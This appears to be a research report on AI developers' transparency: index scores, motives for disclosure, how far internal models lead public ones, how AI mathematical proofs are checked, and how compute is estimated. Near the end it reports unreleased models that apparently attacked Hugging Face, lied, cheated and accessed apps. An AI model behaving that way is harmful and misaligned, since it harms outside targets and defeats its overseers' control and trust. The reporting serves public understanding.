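### How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is real?

Of the 17-point fall, 11 points come from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The five companies that dropped out after the 2024 edition had averaged about 63, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

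| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who drafted the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

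The last column matters because a company that drafts its own report can include facts that outsiders could not have found. In 2025 the index team had to draft reports for six of the 13 companies, and those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Without Anthropic and Mistral, the table's average falls by less than 2 points, from 56 to 54. The drop is this small only because large gains at IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five companies. The median change is a loss of 6 points whether or not Anthropic and Mistral are included.

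Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something the team could hardly miss, such as a change log or the model's weights. Companies that drafted their own reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. The others do seem more secretive, but the gap is much smaller than on the full index, so the team probably also missed some information or could not get it.

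The researchers also changed most of the indicators, keeping only nine, adapting 36 and adding 55. They made several stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, for example by requiring companies to disclose only their five largest data sources. The changes probably lowered scores overall, but nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules.

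Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its data. Mistral's flagship model went from downloadable to closed. Wan and colleagues also list Meta, which first disclosed the number of chips it used and later gave only their type and the total hours they ran. But Meta's change makes training compute easier to estimate, because the number of chips is of little use without the time they ran.

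The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, is also suspect. The researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked the companies for reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that each company revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. OpenAI, scored on GPT-4 both times, gained a single point. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking companies for information. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though the team had contacted a different mix of companies.

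The record supports a decline in openness at OpenAI, Meta and Mistral and an improvement at IBM and Writer, but not the claim that the industry as a whole became 17 points less open.

### Motives for withholding and for announcing

Companies mostly say they withhold information because of rivals. Anthropic said it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property when it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators. For some of its refusals, Google argued in more detail that a compute figure, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could help rivals or attackers reconstruct its approach. This argument has some merit, because training compute for a typical language model is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these can estimate the third. IBM and Writer, which had no lead at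 the frontier to protect, published their compute.

Google also cited security as a reason for withholding its data sources, since attackers who knew them could plant harmful material there for the model to learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the general problem the "transparency-security trade-off". Its severity depends on what a developer discloses. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think they could do so with little or no loss of security. Disclosure can also raise the risk of misuse. A developer can publish a model's score on a test of biological knowledge without much danger, but publishing the answers could help someone make a weapon.

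The risk of lawsuits gives developers another reason to withhold information. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a company that lists its training data may give future plaintiffs evidence. Published risk tests could also help an injured customer argue that the company knew of a danger. This may partly explain why 12 of the 13 companies published capability results at release but only four published risk results.

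Developers also have commercial reasons to publish. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 on the index, against 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, and can demand documents in return. Publishing roadmaps and record scores helps attract investors. Researchers want to publish because their careers depend on it, so a secretive laboratory may have to pay them more or lose some to rivals.

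Developers also publish to influence policy. OpenAI hoped that its handling of GPT-2 would start a wider discussion of publication norms. A developer that is first to describe a danger can shape how governments respond to it. The warning may still be true, but outsiders have reason to check whether the proposed remedy would benefit the developer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Most of these motives also give developers reason to compromise by announcing what a model can do and withholding how it was made.

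### Would more openness be better?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness has different effects depending on whether a developer is open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term because useful technology would spread faster. He also thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably be good in the long term.

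He was more worried about openness in source code and science, and possibly in capabilities. If every developer can copy the leader, the leader's advantage will be small. A developer only a few weeks ahead cannot stop for six months to make its system safer without losing first place. Openness could therefore make the final stage of a race more dangerous, even if each publication did some good.

*Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams developing AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The team with the best resulting performance wins, and a winner that took little care is likely to cause a disaster. In the model, the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much caution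 to give up to win, and the leader knows this too.

If that is right, the scores that outside forecasters want are also the ones that could intensify the race. But the result assumes that poorly informed teams make sensible guesses about their rivals. If they overestimate their rivals, secrecy can start a race instead of slowing one down. In the late 1950s, for example, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and demanded a faster build-up, although the United States was ahead. Frontier developers also test one another's released models, so they learn little from public benchmark scores for those models that they could not soon measure themselves. They would learn much more from scores for unreleased models.

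*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examined the claim that secrecy prevents misuse and compared AI research with software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can write a fix and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that one cannot assume the same for AI. If a publication makes convincing fake text easier to produce, nobody can send out a fix that makes readers harder to fool. They also stressed that withholding a method achieves little if attackers would soon discover it themselves. The GPT-2 copy from Brown suggests that this can happen within months.

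Bostrom's distinctions remain more useful than a general argument for or against openness. An outsider can, without contradiction, want developers to publish test results and safety methods but keep training recipes secret. The index gives developers a point for disclosing each of these.

### Does silence reveal weakness?

Economists argue that developers should end up disclosing their quality even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose four developers have models with qualities of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders know the four possible qualities, and they value a silent developer at the average quality of those they expect to stay silent.

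| Developers still silent | Value outsiders put on silence | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 50, 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |

The best developer discloses so that outsiders don't mistake it for an average one. That lowers the average quality of those that haven't disclosed, so the next best discloses too, and so on. The last developer gains nothing by disclosing, but outsiders can infer its quality because it hasn't disclosed.

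The argument depends on outsiders knowing that every developer has a result to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad results can stay hidden when outsiders don't know this. Suppose four of eight developers have run no test, and their average quality is 60. The other four have results of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Once the top two have disclosed, the average of the six that remain silent is (4 × 60 + 50 + 30) / 6, or about 53. The developer with a result of 50 stays silent because disclosing would lower outsiders' estimate of its quality from 53 to 50, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a developer that never ran the test. With these numbers, it will keep hiding the result as long as more than a third of all developers have nothing to disclose.

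The process can also stop if disclosure harms the developer. If each of the four developers would lose 25 points by publishing because it helps rivals, the best one keeps 65 and still prefers that to the 60 it would get by staying silent. Outsiders then value a silent developer at 50, and the developer with a quality of 70 would keep only 45 by publishing, so it stays silent. If outsiders had expected it to publish, they would have valued a silent developer at 40, and it would have published. Expectations can therefore sustain themselves. Once customers expect a system card with every frontier model, a developer without one looks worse than it would have before they expected it.

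Real markets fall between these cases. Alan Mathios found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, every low-fat salad dressing in his sample had a label and most high-fat ones did not. Sellers disclosed good news, as the theory predicts, but disclosure stopped well before the worst product. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found another reason for this in laboratory experiments. People who were told nothing guessed too high because they underestimated how often silence meant bad news.

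Scores on famous benchmarks come close to the Grossman and Milgrom case, because customers expect every developer to have run those tests and publishing a score takes little effort. Less familiar tests fit Dye's case better. If a launch post covers twelve benchmarks, outsiders don't know whether the developer ran twelve or forty, so a missing score could mean that the model did poorly or that the developer never ran the test. The overlap between training data and test questions is an extreme example. No company adequately discloses it, so no individual company looks bad for leaving it out.

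All three versions also assume that developers want to appear as capable as possible, but an AI developer may prefer to hide a strong result from rivals or regulators. Its silence would then be a sign of progress, as Flyorov thought the silence of Western physicists was. Two cases from 2025 show how little one can infer from missing documents alone. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took up the matter. Llama 4 disappointed many users, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of a popular chatbot ranking.

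Outsiders could infer more from a missing result if they knew which tests a developer had run. To address a similar problem with drug trials, many leading medical journals have since 2005 refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A developer could likewise announce its list of tests before seeing the results, or promise that outside evaluators could publish whatever they found. None of the 12 companies graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had committed to letting evaluators report independently and without suppression. Without such a commitment, outsiders can infer the most from a missing result when the developer reported that test for each of its earlier models but not for the newest one.

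## What can outsiders learn about models they cannot use?

Outsiders cannot test a model that a developer keeps to itself, but they can examine any of its work that the developer publishes. In 2026 that work often consisted of mathematical proofs, which are unusually useful to outsiders because checking a proof does not require access to the model.

### How far ahead are internal models?

For seven models, enough dates are public to estimate at least roughly how long each existed before outsiders could use it.

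| Model | Earliest evidence that it existed | First disclosure by the developer | General release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late March 2026, in leaked drafts | Late March 2026, confirming the leak | None known; selected organisations from 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
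| OpenAI's Erdős unit-distance model | May 2026 | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 1 August 2026 | About 1 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least a month |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | 28 August 2026, when training began | 8 September 2026 | None by 29 November 2026 | At least 12 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Late September 2026 | Cancelled; planned for October 2026 | Not applicable |

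OpenAI gave training dates for only two of these models, GPT-4 and the one behind its Navier–Stokes proof. For the others, the first date is when evidence of the model surfaced, and staff may have been using it for months by then.

GPT-4 has the longest known lag before release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement, so the model it released in March 2023 was not quite the one it had in August 2022. Some people also used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft's new Bing search engine began running on an early version in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed this only on the day OpenAI announced the model.

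Even specialists can get these dates wrong. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) places the olympiad result in August 2025, but on 20 July Asher (2025) was already writing on a mathematics forum about OpenAI's announcement. He also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computing power the model had used.

A developer's statement about when it trained a model can leave outsiders unsure how long passed before release. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released the first version seven months before he wrote and an upgrade three months before. He didn't make clear which version he meant, so the time between training and release could have been from two to nine months.

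GPT-6 Astra's lag is a minimum for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited its results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The programmer Simon Willison discussed the results on 1 August, about a month before Astra's release, but OpenAI did not say when it first had that version.

At the recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a six-month lag is worth about 7 points. The developer's lead also grows while outsiders wait for the next release:

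lead = r × (L + t)

Here r is the rate of progress, L the release lag of the latest public model, and t the time since its release. If GPT-6 Astra's lag was one month, OpenAI's internal lead was a little over 1 point on the day of release and about 4 points when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it 75 days later. The later figure is as large as the measured gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. With a six-month lag, the lead would have grown from 7 points to about 10 over the same period.

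These figures are based on the assumption that models inside a company improve at the same steady pace as public ones. If AI speeds up research at a company, the developer's lead in points can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. At twice the usual pace, a six-month lag would mean a 14-point lead.

A single large jump would also make the average pace a poor guide, and OpenAI claims to have seen one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes "a step change in performance" in a model whose training began six days before Astra's release. On 8 September, five days after the release, OpenAI called this model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", but the post gives no benchmark scores, so outsiders cannot place the model on Epoch's scale.

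They also had little chance of noticing it earlier. In the week of Astra's launch, Sam Altman told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). OpenAI was by then using the stronger model on some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and he may have meant that model, but readers could reasonably have assumed he meant Astra.

### From "not that far ahead" to "far more powerful"

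In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the capable models inside the labs were "not that far ahead from what the public has access to for free", a remark Simon Willison quoted on his blog. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI was already working on the project that led to o1, which scored 14 points above GPT-4o. Either the strongest reasoning models didn't exist yet when Murati spoke, or she was using "not that far" loosely.

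*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources say both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

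More than two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate is real. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that the models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays to the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

The sources are much weaker evidence of the size of the gap. Axios printed no scores to quantify "far more powerful". Employees who fear a model have a reason to stress its strength, and their employers have little commercial reason to correct them, since OpenAI was raising money that month and Anthropic had just gone public. Still, the employees' account is consistent with OpenAI's signed statement about the Navier–Stokes model and the mathematics OpenAI has published since. The lead in late 2026 was probably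 larger than a lag of one to three months would normally produce, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

### Will developers keep their best models internal?

In August and September 2025, before most of the cases in the table, Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had left one. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like company culture or government intervention.

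According to the study's abstract, a higher number, 17 of the 25, expected that companies would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The figures are compatible, because someone can expect more internal models without expecting every company to keep its best model internal.

Participants mentioned competition most often, saying in 12 interviews that selling a model that speeds up research would also speed up rivals. In 10 interviews, they mentioned scarce computing power. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. On those figures, a developer would be worse off renting the same computing to customers for less than $1,000,000.

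A PhD student predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it private, and sell smaller models "distilled" from it, meaning trained on its output. Outsiders would then learn only a lower limit on what the large model can do, however thoroughly they tested the smaller ones.

Participants in ten interviews, however, said financial pressure makes secrecy less likely. A startup founder argued that people overestimate the chance of secrecy because holding a model back is expensive, and the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Participants in seven interviews expected governments to intervene if a company tried to keep such a model to itself.

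Ten of 20 interviewees are too few to support a forecast, and the sample leans towards people who already take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the interviews into categories.

Events since then have given some support to each view. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement, as the minority would have expected. But by the end of November it had not released the Navier–Stokes model. The employees who spoke to Axios also gave more weight to a reason few interviewees had stressed, that the companies might not be able to control the models they released.

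### What a machine-checked proof shows

Outsiders cannot verify an unreleased model's benchmark scores, but they can check any of its proofs that the developer publishes. Developers now often publish proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from the ones before. Anyone can run this check, and it is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

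Lean confirms only that the argument proves the statement written in the file, so people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof, because any even number 2n equals 1 + (2n − 1). The file would then contain a correct proof of a trivial statement labelled as Goldbach's conjecture. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that reviewers also have to look for unfinished steps and extra assumptions.

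OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a good test of what outsiders can establish. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing), and f any outside force, such as a propeller. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

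The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier-Stokes equations. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, in which a smooth force sets a resting fluid spinning into an ever narrower vortex. This answers the official problem but doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published version was narrower than the first announcement. OpenAI also said it did not intend to claim the prize.

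Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. They could gain that confidence without using the model or even knowing its name.

It is less clear what the proof shows about the model, because OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of it at once as agents and staff guided their work. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. Staff assigned different statements to different groups. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, staff collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. The agents found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

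Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars. This is plausible, since the agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output while solving the problem, which would cost $5.2 million at the price OpenAI later set for GPT-6.2 Astra, $40 per million tokens. The result therefore shows what the model can do with thousands of copies, a very large budget and some direction from experts. A customer using one copy for an afternoon might get far less from it.

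### Who deserves the credit?

An announced result is also weaker evidence of a model's ability if the model had help that outsiders don't know about. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems using various AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work and benefited from it.

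OpenAI denied this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that no one had looked up specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but conceded that it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider worry about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

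Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. In the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, Buckmaster and Alpöge found a singularity with a smooth outside force, whereas OpenAI's agents found one with no outside force. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly. But it admits that it started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Even a vague rumour like that is very useful, because it suggests that a problem people had struggled with for decades is now worth spending millions of dollars of computing on.

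Both teams also relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had spent years developing a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of smooth layers. Their version did not meet the prize's conditions because the combined force was not smooth enough. The AI systems made a large contribution by supplying the missing step, but a reader who heard only that AI had solved a 90-year-old problem would overestimate how much of the solution it had found alone.

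Anthropic faced a similar dispute in the same month, when it announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory work can confirm that the enzymes do what Anthropic claims, but outsiders would need to see what the group told Claude, and when, to judge how much Claude contributed.

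### A checked proof from an unidentified model

In November 2026, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof only in Lean, because a written version would have exceeded 250,000 machine-generated pages. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the code has 17 million lines, and that two independent groups announced "full confidence" in it the next day.

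If the proof survives further review, outsiders will have confirmed one of the most important results in mathematics within days of hearing about it. They still don't know exactly which model helped find it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name a version of Claude, while Mills describes it as an unreleased "research" version. A forecaster who wants to plot the result has no release name, training date or scores.

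The forecaster also cannot easily separate Claude's ability from Alpöge's. He steered the research towards a promising approach that built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". His account deserves some weight because, although he works for the company that makes Claude, he is giving away credit that most mathematicians would want to keep.

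### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the model it had used for Navier–Stokes had solved more than 100 open problems. It did not name any of them, so mathematicians had nothing to check for several weeks. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as "a broad range of new mathematical results". OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, since one discovery can have several proofs or consequences.

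Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Anyone can verify those by running Lean, though someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original result. Experts have to read the other 58%, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of these may contain errors.

Errors soon appeared in the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the watchdog site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign in one proof also affected two related papers. OpenAI revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the 2% is a minimum for the share with errors because reviewers had barely started. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the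 results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain mistakes, possibly serious ones.

A correct proof is also of little use if nobody can follow it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects experts' widely varying reactions to OpenAI's release. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics.

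A correct proof is not necessarily new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was wrong. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that he marked a problem "open" if he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The proof checker Lean would not have caught the mistake, because the old proofs could all have been correct.

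Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to name the model, the prompts and the computing used for each math result, and to avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI followed this advice only in part. It published summaries of the model's reasoning and said that results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but it withheld the prompts, the model's name and the computing used for each problem.

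The missing prompts matter because OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If this is true, the model can do research-level mathematics without the thousands of copies and the expert guidance behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which would be a much larger advance for ordinary users. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The Lean files cannot verify it, since the same file could come from one prompt or many.

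Engadget wrote that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings and said only that the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions.

### The effect of unreported attempts

A model's failures on other problems don't make its proof any less correct, but outsiders need to know about them to estimate how often the model succeeds. Suppose one model solves 40 of the 4,000 open problems it tries, and another solves 40 of 400. The first succeeds 1% of the time and the second 10%, but outsiders can't see this difference if the developers announce only the solutions.

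Repeated attempts at the same problem have a similar effect. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. If it succeeded, the developer could truthfully announce that its model had solved the problem, although the model would almost certainly fail for a user who tried once.

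On the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, AI solved 2 (3%) in a run with a fixed budget and 5 (7%) across all attempts. Both figures are accurate, but an announcement of "five Erdős problems solved" would leave out the 63 unsolved problems and the extra attempts.

OpenAI credited ten results to its internal version of Astra and reported a cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens, which Willison (2026) took to be the cost of each problem. He pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without getting a result.

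OpenAI disclosed more with the 722 manuscripts, saying that it had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of roughly 9%. This estimate is rough because a family may not correspond to one problem, some proofs may be wrong, and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it considered minor.

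Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians could then see whether it fails on particular subjects or kinds of argument, which an overall success rate doesn't show. They also don't know who chose all the problems. Several told Scientific American that some questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed some of them itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine on this point. A model that can choose its own questions may choose ones it can answer, so its success rate would not be comparable with that of a model given someone else's list.

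The simplest remedy is for outsiders to set the problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an internal model's attempts, made in February 2026, at all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions written by leading mathematicians. Because the number of problems was public, OpenAI could not hide a failure by leaving it out. The failures were still hard to count, since the problems come from specialised fields and experts had to judge the answers. Ten problems is also a very small sample, and OpenAI could choose whether to take part.

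### Models that become known through incidents

Outsiders sometimes learn about an internal model because something went wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI showed that an unreleased model could do mathematics when it announced that the model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had suspended internal access to the same general-purpose model after unexpected behaviour, and had since restored it. Outsiders also learned from this disclosure that staff were using the model for other work and that it was designed to run by itself for very long periods.

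A developer has less control over when the public learns what an unreleased model can do if the model affects somebody else. Mills attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so the first public evidence of what the models could do came from the target.

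The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra mainly through its cancellation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI would have had good reason to publish scores at the October launch if the tests had gone well. Outsiders now know more about why OpenAI rejected the model than about how capable it was.

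Incident reports can give forecasters a date by which a model was in use, which launch posts often omit. Forecasters cannot use them to count a developer's internal models, because models that cause no incidents don't appear in them.

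## How do outsiders estimate a developer's computing power and model size?

Most frontier developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders try to work it out from other evidence. A developer can keep a model internal for months, but training it takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a town. Chipmakers report their sales, local authorities publish permits, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of the sites.

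### Calculating training compute

The main formula is

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs.

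Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 35%. Then

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider usually has to guess some of these numbers. With the same chips, the result in units of 10^26 FLOP changes as follows:

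| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 35% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, and the number of chips can be just as uncertain. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. But the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anyone who assumed the run used the whole cluster would have overestimated its computing power threefold. The number format also matters, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

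Outsiders who know a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on can estimate its training compute without guessing about hardware. The total number of operations is roughly six times the product of the two numbers, because each training token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, then by six. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the figure OpenAI published. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. For those models, the formula counts only the active parameters.

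The formula helps little when a developer keeps both the parameter count and the token count secret. A total of 10^26 FLOP could come from training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens. The formula also misses much of the computation in reinforcement learning, during which a model generates many attempts at each task.

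As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a typical model would need to match those scores. This method overestimates compute when a developer's training is unusually efficient. Epoch also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

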